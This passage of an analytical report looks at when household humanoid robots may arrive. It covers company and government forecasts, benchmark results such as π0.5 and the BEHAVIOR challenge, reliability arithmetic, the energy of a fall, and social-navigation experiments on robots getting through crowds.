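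Figure, a Californian rival, has been less specific about dates. Its head, Brett Adcock, told Fortune (2023) that "We can sell millions of humanoids, billions maybe," if they could do jobs that employers can't fill, but he gave no year to check the claim against. At the time, the company had no prototype ready for market and had just released a 38-second video of its robot walking. In September 2026 Figure reported that its robots had completed 56% of household-task trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, and it conceded that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

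*Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots Near 'ChatGPT Moment'* (Jungco, 2026) reports that Wang Xingxing, who runs the Chinese robot maker Unitree, told a Beijing conference in August that the industry is close to the point where a robot can enter an unfamiliar home, take a simple command and succeed at about 80% of tasks. That would be a great research achievement, but it would frustrate a household. A robot with ten chores a day would fail at two of them on average, and if the failures were independent, it would complete all ten on only about 11% of days (0.8^10). "Close" is also vague. A day after Jungco's article, a headline on Fortune's *Home robots* page said that the head of a company famous for a backflipping robot thought the "ChatGPT moment" was years away.

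### Tesla's dates for Optimus

Elon Musk has given more dates than anyone else, and enough of them have passed to measure how fast they slip. He announced Tesla's humanoid, later named Optimus, in 2021. In April 2024 he said Optimus would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of that year and deliveries to other companies would begin in 2025. Morris (2024) reported that three months later he moved useful work inside Tesla to 2025 and, "hopefully", high production for other companies to 2026.

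Early in 2025, Musk told investors that Tesla would build and use 10,000 Optimus robots that year, or at least several thousand. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Optimus Plans Evaporated* (2025) cites a report in *The Information* that Tesla abandoned the plan that summer. Fast Company's *Elon Musk fails to deliver on his Cybercab and Optimus promises* cites two supply-chain sources who said Tesla had built close to 1,000 by January 2026. The article says none was doing meaningful factory work, while Musk said they were doing simple tasks. He also warned that early production would be "agonizingly slow" before it became "insanely fast", a remark Fortune (2026) presented alongside his earlier dates.

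Production then sped up. Tesla was making several hundred robots a week by September, though Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, relays a report that the robots' hands break and their AI can't handle new situations. At that rate Tesla could come near the 5,000 robots Musk had promised for 2026, which would be the first of his Optimus numbers to prove roughly accurate. But that number counts robots built, while his earlier promises were about useful work.

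In October 2026 Musk predicted deliveries to outside companies around the end of 2027, about fourteen months away. His April 2024 promise, read most generously, gave Tesla until the end of 2025, which was then about twenty months away. Over those two and a half years, the date moved back by roughly ten months per year. Every earlier date has slipped, although that doesn't prove the latest one is wrong.

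Tesla now puts industrial customers ahead of homes. In March 2026 Lichtenberg reported a target of public sales by the end of 2027. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that by October this date applied to companies with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs. Musk said the AI, hands and reliability still needed work, including making sure that a robot doesn't wear out after a month. Tesla has no fleet of robots gathering data as its cars do, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them to practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy".

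Tesla has designed its Fremont line to build a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports that Musk aims to reach that rate by the end of 2027, while Lambert's account of the same earnings call says he expected it to take at least a year and possibly longer. Musk's pay deal gives him ten years to sell a million robots to customers, among other goals, according to Mint's *Inside Elon Musk's Optimus robot project*. One year of full production at Fremont would supply that many. The pay target is therefore far less demanding than the dates Musk gives in public, but boards tend to set pay targets that an executive can reach, so the gap doesn't reveal what Tesla privately expects.

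### Japan's official targets

Officials set government targets based on what they want to pay for, so a missed target is not a forecasting error. Quoting a target as a prediction makes it look better supported than it is.

Japan's Moonshot programme funds ambitious research with deadlines decades away. The Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 3* sets a 2030 target of developing AI robots that "behave well with humans under certain conditions" and that over 90% of people feel comfortable with. By 2050, the robots should also match or exceed human physical abilities and grow in harmony with human life.

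Unlike most company promises, the 2030 target includes a number for acceptance. But it doesn't specify the conditions, the people, or how long they must spend with the robot. Ninety per cent of visitors to a science museum might feel comfortable with a slow robot behind a rope, but the same figure would mean much more if it came from care-home residents after six months with one.

The programme's current projects suggest that robots will not reach homes and care until well after 2030. *Moonshot Goal 3*, published by JST, the agency that manages the research, lists fourteen projects chosen in fiscal 2026. One is for a care humanoid called AIREC and follows an earlier project that aimed to bring a general-purpose robot into housework, customer service and nursing by 2050. Another team is designing a humanoid with wheeled feet for pavements and will study how it behaves when it passes or accompanies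 people. Others are still working on skin that senses touch, hands that do little harm when the software fails, and ways to tell from body signals that a person finds a robot's help uncomfortable. Only one of the fourteen descriptions gives 2030 as a date for putting robots to work, at "limited work sites" in a project about places such as construction sites. Another team aims to build humanoids that by 2050 can do any physical task one could reasonably give a part-time worker.

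A separate national strategy, which the government revised in 2026, aims for 10 million AI robots in Japan by 2040. That is twice the five million industrial robots that the International Federation of Robotics counted at work worldwide in 2025. *Japan Wants 10 Million AI Robots Operating by 2040* (Ticong, 2026) lists manufacturing, infrastructure maintenance, defence, and health and care among the 18 sectors the target covers, so Japan could meet it with hardly any robots among the public. The industry ministry has commissioned a ¥380 billion project (about $2.3 billion) this fiscal year to develop AI for robots, and support could reach ¥1 trillion over five years.

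### Market projections and the growth they need

Bank of America's analysts project 3 billion humanoids by 2060, twice the number of cars today, with 62% of them in homes. Lichtenberg, summarizing their report, calls the household humanoid "a 2040s story" and expects humanoids to reach warehouses and factories first. The analysts also expect the cost of parts for a Chinese-made humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to under $17,000 in 2030. Banks have a financial interest in large future markets because they earn fees when companies raise money and clients trade shares.

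Their main reason is that ageing countries are short of workers, so employers will take robots even before the robots are as good as people. This is a sound argument that buyers exist, but it doesn't show that anyone can build what they want. Japan has been short of care workers for years, and the expected dates for its care robots still slipped. Brooks starts from the same ageing population and concludes that many people now aged 40 to 65 will end up with nobody to look after them.

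Brooks mentions an unnamed company head who promises humanoids in 10% of US households by 2030. According to Richard van Hooijdonk, Morgan Stanley has forecast the same share for 2035 and equates it to about 15 million robots. If 15,000 humanoids were shipped worldwide in 2025, which is a rough assumption and not a verified count, and that was also the number in use, reaching 15 million would require growth by a factor of 1,000. Reaching it by 2030 would require the number to grow by a factor of 1,000^(1/5) ≈ 3.98 each year, or almost fourfold.

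| Claim or record | From | To | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed company head, 10% of US households by 2030 | 15,000 (assumed) | 15 million | Almost fourfold, for 5 years |
| Morgan Stanley, the same share by 2035 | 15,000 (assumed) | 15 million | Twofold, for 10 years |
| Bank of America, worldwide shipments 2026–2030 | 90,000 a year | 1.2 million a year | 91%, for 4 years |
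| Bank of America, humanoids in the world by 2060 | 15,000 (assumed) | 3 billion | 42%, for 35 years |
| Falcon 9 rocket, total launches, as achieved | 46 | 582 | 37%, for 8 years |

The weak starting figure matters less than one might fear. If the true number for 2025 was 30,000, the company head still needs growth of about three and a half times a year, and Bank of America needs 39% instead of 42%. (Lichtenberg gives the bank's growth in shipments as 86% a year, but its own end points work out at 91%.)

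Brooks uses the rocket as an example of a complex technology that spread very quickly, though his launch counts give growth of 37% a year, not the 38% he states. Bank of America's figure of 3 billion humanoids by 2060 requires somewhat faster growth than the rocket's, sustained for more than four times as long. However, rocket launches are a poor model for a consumer product, and fast growth is easiest at the start, when a company moves from building robots by hand to using a production line. If the bank's shipment forecasts to 2030 prove right, about 2.4 million humanoids will exist by then, and reaching 3 billion by 2060 would take growth of 27% a year. The last years may be the hardest, because if a humanoid lasts ten years, the world would have to make 300 million a year just to replace the ones that wear out.

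The promise for 2030 is inconsistent with the bank's numbers, which put worldwide humanoid shipments from 2026 to 2030 at 2.4 million. Even if all of those robots went to American homes, they would be about a sixth of what the company head needs. Brooks says that such promises imply adoption "many orders of magnitude" faster than that of phones or the internet, but he gives no growth figures for either. His claim is exaggerated, and the shipment numbers are enough to reject the promise without it.

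In 1998, six years after he and his students began building their first humanoid, he was himself showing audiences a slide with, by his account, pretty much the same pitch that humanoid companies make to investors today. Twenty-eight years later, the millions of home robots from another company he co-founded are floor cleaners, not humanoids.

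## Tests of movement and handling in ordinary surroundings

Sergey Levine's date of 2030 and Rodney Brooks's later ones depend on how well robots can handle ordinary objects in unfamiliar homes. Several teams measured this in 2025 and 2026. Their robots improved quickly, but in the harder tests they still failed about half the time.

### How a vision-language-action model works

Most of these robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a language instruction into robot movements. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence, the company Levine co-founded, built and ran one.

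1. The engineers start with a network that has already learned from images and text on the web, so it connects the word "plate" with pictures of plates.
2. People take robots through chores while a computer records the camera images, the positions of the joints and the movements. Physical Intelligence had about 400 hours of this from wheeled, two-armed robots in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as fixed robot arms, laboratory robots and captioned pictures.
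3. Training adjusts the network so that it gives a higher probability to the recorded movement. In symbols, it maximises log π(a | o, ℓ), where o is what the robot senses, ℓ is the instruction and a is the next short stretch of movement.
4. When the robot is working, the network first outputs a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate". A smaller part of the network then produces the movement, starting from random numbers and refining them in ten steps. It sets new targets for the arms and wheels 50 times a second, and simple controllers make the motors follow.

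The last two outputs combine as π(a, s | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, s) × π(s | o, ℓ), where a is the movement, s the subtask, o the robot's observations and ℓ the original instruction. The movement depends on the instruction only through the subtask, so when the subtask is badly chosen, the robot moves competently but doesn't help. For example, Black and colleagues saw their robot open and close a drawer several times while it was putting things away.

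The system has no separate path planner or collision detector. If a child runs past, the robot will avoid the child only if the network has learned to do so from its training data.

A network that copies demonstrations can do well in a familiar kitchen by learning where the sink is. According to Black and colleagues, researchers usually test these models in places that closely match the training data. Robots sold to customers, however, have to work in homes that are not in that data. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) adds that homes, unlike factories, contain a vast range of unfamiliar objects and require long sequences of actions. Long sequences are hard because small errors accumulate and because the same view can call for different actions. For example, a closed fridge looks the same before and after the robot has put the milk away.

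### Homes that the robot had not seen

Black and colleagues tested their robots in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots had to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket. Many of these tasks took two to five minutes. The score was roughly the share of steps completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink got about 50%. The researchers report consistent success over ten trials of each task, but that is a very small sample. Even ten successes in ten trials would be compatible with a true success rate of 74%, which would produce such a run about 5% of the time.

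Their experiment in mock kitchens and bedrooms is more informative. They trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, and performance generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test rooms. So a robot can learn enough for simple tidying from about a hundred other homes. However, the model's scores fell significantly without data from other kinds of robots.

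The robot still failed with unfamiliar drawer handles and stiff cabinets, and its own arm sometimes hid the spill it was supposed to wipe. The robot also had little memory, which matters for jobs that involve several rooms or require knowing where things are kept.

Figure's 56% in 30 unfamiliar homes isn't directly comparable, because Figure counted completed trials while Black and colleagues gave credit for completed steps.

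Physical Intelligence released a successor to π0.5 in April 2026. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the new model as a steerable generalist. Other teams still build on π0.5 and compare their own robots against it.

### Long chores in a simulator

Real homes are poor places to test robots because no two teams can use the same one. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025), a contest run from Stanford, gave every team the same 50 household tasks in a simulator and more than 1,200 hours of demonstrations to learn from. The 2026 round had 100 tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. In each task, software controls a simulated robot with wheels and two-fingered grippers. The robot has to finish within one and a half times the average time a person took when operating it in the demonstrations. The average demonstration lasted about six minutes.

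A full success means meeting every goal condition. BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* instead ranks teams by Q-score, which gives partial credit, so meeting three of four conditions scores 0.75.

The 2025 winner of the BEHAVIOR-1K challenge fully completed 12.4% of its attempts, according to Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge*. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the runner-up completed 41.2% a year later. The 2025 winners came ninth in 2026 with an improved version of their system, described in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026). *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and its partner Anyverse Dynamics, reports 45.4% on the public test cases.

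| System | Tasks | Test cases | Q-score | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective, 2025 winner | 50 | Hidden | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| He and colleagues, 2026 runner-up | 100 | Hidden | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Larchenko and colleagues, ninth in 2026 | 100 | Public | 0.446 | 27.3% |
| *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* | 100 | Public | 0.641 | 45.4% |

The best full-success rate on the hidden tests more than tripled in a year. Changes to the tasks explain little of the gain. The 2026 round kept the old 50 tasks and added 50 new ones. The learned model of Larchenko and colleagues scored 0.371 on the old tasks and 0.392 on all 100, which implies 0.413 on the new ones, so the new tasks were only slightly easier. The organisers also made the contest harder by cutting the time limit from twice the average demonstration length to one and a half times.

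Partial credit makes the robots look more useful than they are. The runner-up's failed attempts met about 35% of the goal conditions on average, calculated from its two scores. A chore left a third done, for example with the fridge open, may be worse for a householder than one not started.

BEHAVIOR is also a weak test of unfamiliar homes. The challenge uses seven houses, and teams get 200 demonstrations of every task. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) explains that the scorer checks the goal conditions at the end of an attempt. A robot that breaks a vase on its way to the sink therefore loses no points, unless the vase is part of the goal.

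Scores that teams measure themselves call for some caution. *Openpi Comet* (2025) reports 0.345 in its team's validation runs, but the team scored 0.251 on the hidden test. Another team, He and colleagues, had no such drop, scoring 0.613 in their own runs and 0.615 on the hidden test. The 45.4% could therefore hold up, but the organisers haven't confirmed it.

### General AI models in control of a robot

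Some teams let a general-purpose AI model control the robot through software tools. Larchenko and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this way on 14 tasks. It averaged a Q-score of 0.639, compared with 0.108 for their own trained model. They chose those tasks because Astra had already done better on them in trials, so the gap would be smaller on a random selection. But Astra did solve some chores that a model trained on 200 demonstrations of each could not.

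It was also very slow. He and colleagues cite a team that used Astra on all 100 tasks and succeeded in 37%, with one attempt at each. Preparation and execution together took over 400 minutes per task and more than 70 million tokens, the word fragments that such models process. A simulator can pause while the model computes the next move, but milk on a real stove keeps heating. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) announced a timer for each action to keep entries responsive, and the runner-up's system averaged more than two responses a second.

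These systems also get help that a household might not be able or willing to give. For *RoboHarness* (2026), a person wrote a procedure for each of the ten tasks, and the team tried each task five times. The agents in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) get pictures of a successful run and 128 practice attempts at each task, such as putting books in a box, before the test begins.

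### Reliability and recovery

Suppose a home robot performs 50 actions a day, such as picking up a cup, and gets 99% of them right. It will fail once every two days on average. If the failures are independent, about 61% of days will have none (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). To fail only once a month on average, it must get 99.93% of its actions right, and to fail only once a year, about 99.995%.

The BEHAVIOR robots are well short of 99.995%. Larchenko and colleagues divided the 100 tasks into 413 stages, about four per task. If every task had four equally hard stages, a success rate of 41.2% would correspond to about 80% per stage (0.412^(1/4) ≈ 0.80). This figure is rough because the tasks differ a great deal and a stage can contain several actions.

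A failure matters less if the robot notices and corrects it. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* tests this on a real robot making pour-over coffee, which takes about four minutes. After the robot fumbled one of two steps with the filter, trying again worked in 14 of 100 trials for one step and 8 of 100 for the other. Adding a small network that uses the history of the attempt to change the next movement raised those numbers to 94 and 82. If our household robot could correct 90% of its failures, the owner would have to step in every 20 days instead of every two.

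That is the most encouraging reliability result here, though it covers only two steps of a single job and doesn't apply to failures that nobody can undo, such as a dropped glass. The same team's robots were much less reliable across 12 tabletop tasks, with 20 trials of each. They succeeded 57.9% of the time, compared with 26.7% for π0.5. The newer model is a big improvement, but a robot that fails this often still needs someone nearby.

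### The case that robots need touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks argued that most humanoid projects are collecting the wrong data because they leave out touch. He thinks the usual training methods can't produce dexterity, however much data companies collect.

Brooks starts his argument with the successes of machine learning in speech, images and text. He points out that engineers put the data into a form based on human perception or language before these systems learned from it, even though the systems seem to have learned everything from raw data.

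For speech, engineers cut sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands, using techniques that telephone companies had developed to keep voices intelligible. For images, they used networks that detect the same pattern anywhere in a picture, an idea from research on cat and monkey brains. For English text, they broke words into about 50,000 common pieces. Nobody has done the equivalent for touch, and we have no established way to record a touch, store it, send it and play it back.

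Brooks then gives evidence that people rely on touch. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

Figure and Tesla said in 2025 that they would train their robots on videos of people doing chores. Other groups have a person operate the robot with little or no touch feedback from its hands. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who estimates from videos that robots trained this way are accurate to between one and three centimetres, which is enough for folding towels.

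Brooks also thinks the robots are learning the wrong thing. They learn to go directly from what they sense to what they do next, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. He concludes that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

The match video is weaker evidence than it looks. The woman, who had no feeling in her fingertips, did light the match, and a home robot that took 28 seconds to do the same might be acceptable. Under the post, Brooks told one reader that the bet on humanoids is that they will match human speed, and told another that he was not arguing about speed. But the task may be harder for a robot that has only cameras, because the woman could still feel with the rest of her hand and had learned the skill with touch.

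Another reader raised a better objection, that enough video might make up for missing touch. Language models mastered language from text alone, which Brooks admits surprised him. Sceptics had thought this impossible because people learn words by connecting them with things. But the same reader noted that text was already available on the scale of the internet, while data on dexterity are not.

A third reader suggested that other sensors could replace touch. Brooks did not dispute this and said his claim was only about training with ordinary cameras alone. That claim is easier to defend, but it leaves a much smaller barrier, since a company can add sensors. Brooks praises an MIT group that attached a robot hand with touch sensors to a glove, so that the robot hand copies the wearer's fingers and records what it touches.

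The recent results fit a limited version of Brooks's view. BEHAVIOR gives the robot camera images, depth and the state of its own body, but no touch, and the runner-up still completed 41% of its attempts. π0.5 tidied rooms with cameras and two-fingered grippers. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes a partial substitute for touch, in which the software judges whether a grip is secure partly by checking that the object moves with the hand. Much of tidying evidently doesn't need a sense of touch. None of these tests required a robot to find a particular object by feel, as Brooks does in the inside pocket of his bag, where he can't see. Robots could therefore take over much of the tidying even if his prediction about hands remains correct.

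### How large the data gap is

In 2025 Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, put the shortage of robot data at 100,000 years, roughly the time a person would need to read all the text that trains a large language model. The 2026 BEHAVIOR demonstrations total about 1,950 hours, or 81 days.

If robots needed 100,000 years of experience, the 10,000 to 20,000 robots in Tesla's planned Optimus Academy would take five to ten years of non-stop work to collect it. But nobody knows whether an hour of wiping tables teaches as much as an hour of reading, so Goldberg's figure is more useful for judging the size of the problem than for predicting a date. Goldberg thinks conventional engineering can help close the gap by getting robots into useful jobs, where they can collect data.

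Optimists answer that robots don't have to collect everything themselves. They have some evidence for each of three other sources.

- **Data from other robots and the web.** The π0.5 experiments support this most directly, since nearly all the examples in its first training phase came from such sources and leaving out the other robots made it worse.
- **Video.** He and colleagues used a model that had already learned to predict how a scene will look next, and trained it to output movements as well. They cite controlled comparisons in which a similar model got worse when the researchers removed the training on video. Their own high score is weaker evidence, because their system differed from its rivals in many other ways.
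- **Simulation.** Larchenko and colleagues ran six simulators on one graphics processor, which together went faster than real time. Simulated practice is cheap, but all the BEHAVIOR scores come from the simulator itself, so they don't show how well the skills carry over to a real kitchen.

Levine's flywheel would add data from robots in use. The companies have hardly started collecting this data in homes, so the support for his idea is still mostly his own argument.

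Too little training, rather than too little data, may have held these robots back in 2025. Larchenko and colleagues concluded that their winning model had not trained for long enough, and in 2026 they worked mostly on longer and more efficient training. Its score on the original 50 tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371, though the organisers supplied no new demonstrations of those tasks. The demonstrations of the 50 new tasks may have helped, but the gain still suggests that teams can get considerably more out of the data they have. More training on those data would not teach a model to use touch, however, because the recordings contain no touch data.

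### The energy of a fall

The robots in π0.5 and BEHAVIOR roll on wheels, so their results don't measure how safely robots walk. Brooks explains that current walking robots are stiff and stay upright by using powerful motors to add a lot of energy whenever they start to tip. When this works, the legs push the extra energy into the ground within a few hundred milliseconds, but if the robot falls anyway, its legs swing freely and can hit someone very hard. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot.

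Even with its motors off, a falling robot releases energy equal to its mass times gravity times the height of its centre of mass (E = mgh). Unitree's G1 weighs about 35 kg and is 1.32 m tall, and 1X's NEO weighs about 30 kg and is 1.68 m tall. The calculation below assumes the centre of mass is at 55% of each robot's height.

| Robot | Mass | Height of centre of mass | Energy of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
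| Unitree G1 | 35 kg | 0.73 m | About 250 joules |
| 1X NEO | 30 kg | 0.92 m | About 270 joules |
| G1 scaled up to NEO's height | 72 kg | 0.92 m | About 650 joules |

The true figures are slightly lower because the centre of mass comes to rest a little above the floor. A 7 kg bowling ball dropped from 3.6 metres also lands with about 250 joules of energy. A falling robot spreads the impact over a larger area, but it could still injure a toddler.

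Multiplying every length of a robot by s multiplies its mass by s³ and the height of its centre of mass by s, so the energy of a fall grows by a factor of s⁴. A robot twice as tall would hit the ground with 16 times the energy. Brooks is right that mass grows by a factor of s³, but he says energy does too, so that a robot twice as big needs eight times the energy. That figure is too low for a fall.

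A larger robot doesn't have to follow Brooks's scaling rule, because its makers can change the design. NEO is 27% taller than the G1 but lighter, and it falls with about 9% more energy. Simple scaling would give it 2.6 times the G1's energy. Brooks's claim is a good warning against assuming that a bigger version of a small robot will be just as safe, but it doesn't show that every full-size humanoid must be eight times as dangerous.

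### What progress in general AI can speed up

Rapid progress in general AI models will probably shorten the wait for home robots, but perhaps not by much, because the robots also need physical data, good hardware, factories and safety testing.

Progress in general AI has clearly helped with reasoning. When Black and colleagues let GPT-4 choose the subtasks in 2025, it did worse than every other method they tried. By late 2026, GPT-6 Astra was solving chores that a specially trained model couldn't. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* cites another comparison, on 42 robot tasks, in which Astra ranked above all 40 publicly available robot models, though it still had trouble with precise and fast movements. Astra's slowness may not last, since the same group uses a large model's corrections to train a smaller one that can respond quickly.

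AI can also help with physical data by labelling videos, building simulations and supervising practice, but data from real homes still come in slowly. It takes at least a month to find out whether an owner is happy with how a robot has put things away for a month, although a thousand robots could be tested in parallel.

Hardware is less likely to keep up with software. Brooks writes that nobody has built jointed fingers with enough strength and durability for real industrial use, and that most robot hands are still two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. Prices can't fall as they did for computer chips, because a robot has to be strong enough to lift real things. In remarks that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Brooks guesses that today's machines might be four times as large as they need to be, in which case prices could fall by a factor of four. The $20,000 NEO could then eventually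 cost $5,000, which would be a big saving for buyers but a small improvement by the standards of computing.

A very capable AI might design better hands and motors, which is the best reason to think that progress in software could spread to hardware. Engineers would still have to build the new parts and test them until they wear out. Manufacturing doesn't seem to be the main obstacle now, since Tesla's production of Optimus has outpaced the robots' skills. It could become the main obstacle if the robots start to work well and millions of people want them.

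A regulator who wants 95% confidence that a robot seriously injures someone less than once in a million hours would need about three million hours of testing without a serious injury, because the upper limit on the injury rate is then roughly three divided by the number of hours. A hundred robots running day and night would take almost three and a half years to reach that total. Ten thousand robots would take under two weeks, but the regulator would first have to let them work among people while they were still unproven. If the company updates the software every month, someone also has to decide whether the hours from the old version still count.

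## Experiments on behaving acceptably around people

The household tests scored robots on how they handled dishes, laundry and coffee. A robot in a shop or station also has to get past people, who keep moving and change course when they see it coming. Roboticists call this social navigation and have worked on it since the 1990s, when a robot called RHINO guided visitors around a museum in Bonn. Dense crowds are still difficult for robots to get through. Language models have made robots much better at talking, but that does little to help them move through a crowd.

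### Getting past people

A robot crossing a station hall has to keep a suitable distance from people, predict where they will walk, choose a path and let them see where it is going.

In the 1960s the anthropologist Edward Hall studied the distances people keep from one another. Some navigation programs use his ideas by giving a path a worse score the closer it comes to somebody, according to a 2013 paper, *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues. This works in a quiet corridor, but in a crowd a robot that must keep a fixed distance soon has nowhere to go. If people stand at random and the robot must stay at least a metre from each, the share of the floor open to it is e^(−πd), where d is the number of people per square metre. At one person per ten square metres, 73% of the floor is open, but at one per two square metres only 21% is, mostly in patches that don't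 connect.

To predict where people will go, a robot usually starts by assuming that they will keep walking at their current speed and in their current direction. The error grows with every second of the forecast, because a person may slow down, turn or stop. The robot then searches for a path that reaches its goal quickly with little risk of a collision, moves a short way along it, and repeats the process with new observations several times a second.

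Readable movement matters because people also try to predict what a robot will do. Trautman and colleagues point out that someone who meets a motionless robot can't tell whether it is switched off or waiting for them to pass. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026) describes passers-by who are startled and dodge when a robot halts abruptly. Braking is therefore not always the safe choice, even if it looks safe when engineers count only collisions.

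### The freezing robot problem

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described a failure of the navigation programs of the time. When the surroundings became complicated enough, the program rated every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stopped or made unnecessary evasive moves.

If ten people are near a path and the program gives each an independent 20% chance of blocking it, the chance that nobody blocks it is 0.8^10, or about 11%. With twenty people, it is about 1%. Other paths through the same crowd look just as bad, so a robot that moves only when a path is probably clear will not move.

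Predicting strangers' movements accurately enough to keep a robot from freezing would be hard. To make the path 90% likely to be clear with ten people nearby, the program would have to bring each person's chance of blocking it down to about 1% (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). Trautman and Krause made a stronger claim, that uncertainty about individuals has little to do with the problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats the argument. Even a robot that knew exactly where everyone was going to walk could freeze, because a dense crowd may contain no gap wide enough for it. People get through such crowds because others make room for them.

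The calculation wrongly assumes that the ten people move as if the robot weren't there. Suppose instead that, nine times out of ten, anyone who would have blocked the path notices the robot and steps aside. Each person's chance of blocking it falls from 20% to 2%, and the path is clear 82% of the time (0.98^10), even though the robot's sensors and its knowledge of each person are no better.

The improvement depends on people noticing. The figure falls to 67% if one of the ten is looking at a phone and won't react, and to 30% if five won't react.

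According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every system before 2010 predicted what people would do and then planned around it. *Move Beyond Trajectories* (2021) warns that robots that plan this way, ignoring their own influence on people, may be too aggressive as well as too timid.

### Planning for people who make way

Trautman and colleagues built a planner that predicts the robot and the people together. In outline, it works like this.

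1. The program predicts a range of possible paths for each person, and for the robot, as though each were alone.
2. It combines these into possible futures for the whole group. The starting probability of each future is the product of the individual probabilities.
3. It marks down any future in which two of them come too close. For each pair at each moment, it multiplies the probability by 1 − α·e^(−r/2h²), where r is the distance between them, h sets the safety margin and α sets how heavily closeness counts. When the two are far apart, the factor is nearly 1 and changes nothing.
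4. It picks the most probable future that remains, and the robot takes the next step of its own path in that future. Then the program starts again with fresh observations.

Imagine a robot and a woman meeting head-on in a corridor. Taken alone, each has an 80% chance of going straight and a 20% chance of stepping aside. Without the third step, the most likely future, at 64%, is that both go straight and collide. Suppose the program multiplies that future by 0.05 and leaves the others alone. After rescaling so that the total is 100%, a collision has a probability of 8%, and there is a 41% chance that only the robot steps aside and a 41% chance that only the woman does. (In the remaining 10%, both do.)

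The tie exposes a weakness in the method, because the calculation doesn't determine who ought to give way. If the designers give more weight to the robot going straight, the most probable future becomes the one in which the woman moves and the robot carries on. This may be efficient, but it isn't polite, and it's dangerous if she is blind or pushing a wheelchair. Trautman and colleagues concede that the method relies on accurate predictions of how people behave, and that its predictions are presumably inaccurate.

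### Crossing a university cafeteria

To test whether this helps, the team drove a robot through the lunchtime crowd in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. It had to travel six metres between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. Ceiling cameras tracked the diners, and the program received the positions of the five people most likely to collide with the robot. The team attempted around 800 runs over about three months and collected 488.

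The researchers couldn't let the robot hit anyone, so they counted a run as unsafe if an operator had to stop it. Operators were supposed to stop the robot when it came within a metre of a person and neither was doing anything to avoid the other.

The team compared planners that expected people to adjust with a non-cooperative planner, which did not. Two of the planners also predicted where diners were heading, using earlier records of where people lingered and how they moved between the food counters. The last column of the table estimates how each planner would have done with the same mix of crowds that the non-cooperative one faced. It is recalculated from the team's counts for each level of crowding.

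| Planner | Expects people to adjust | Predicts destinations | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs in equally dense crowds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative | No | Yes | 63% (80 of 126) | 63% |
| Simple cooperative | Yes | No | 28% (25 of 89) | About 42% |
| Full cooperative | Yes | Yes | 19% (21 of 108) | About 32% |

Trautman and colleagues report that the non-cooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the full cooperative one. This exaggerates the benefit of cooperation, because about 69% of the cooperative planner's runs took place in the three lowest crowd-density bands, compared with 41% of the non-cooperative planner's. In equally dense crowds, the non-cooperative planner was unsafe about twice as often. This estimate is rough because the cooperative planner had only five runs in the two densest bands, all of them unsafe. The evidence still supports the main conclusion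 that the cooperative planner is safer, since neither planner had an unsafe run in the sparsest band and the cooperative one did better in each of the next five.

The non-cooperative robot tended to creep along the walls, where it calculated there were fewer people, but it couldn't steer precisely enough to do this safely. The cooperative robot moved into the crowd, and people made room.

A reactive planner headed straight for the goal and slowed whenever a collision looked possible. It was always safe, but above a density of 0.55 on the team's scale, it stopped and waited for the crowd to thin.

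Six people also took turns driving the robot by hand, keeping it in sight, for 85 runs. They did better than every program at all densities, though the cooperative planner was only slightly slower at most of them. The drivers found crowds above 0.4 challenging and those above 0.8 extremely difficult, and all the planners regularly failed above 0.8. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the machine rather than its software. The reactive planner's top speed was 0.3 metres per second, about a quarter of walking pace, and a slow, wide robot is hard for anyone to steer through a lunch queue.

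The team gives these densities in people per square metre but scaled them so that 1 meant a shoulder-to-shoulder crowd. Trautman elsewhere describes a scene at the top of the scale as 20 people in ten square metres, or two per square metre. *Frozone* (2020), which presents another method of avoiding freezing, calls crowds of up to one person per square metre moderately dense. The cafeteria limit of 0.8 could therefore correspond to well over 0.8 people per square metre in a station.

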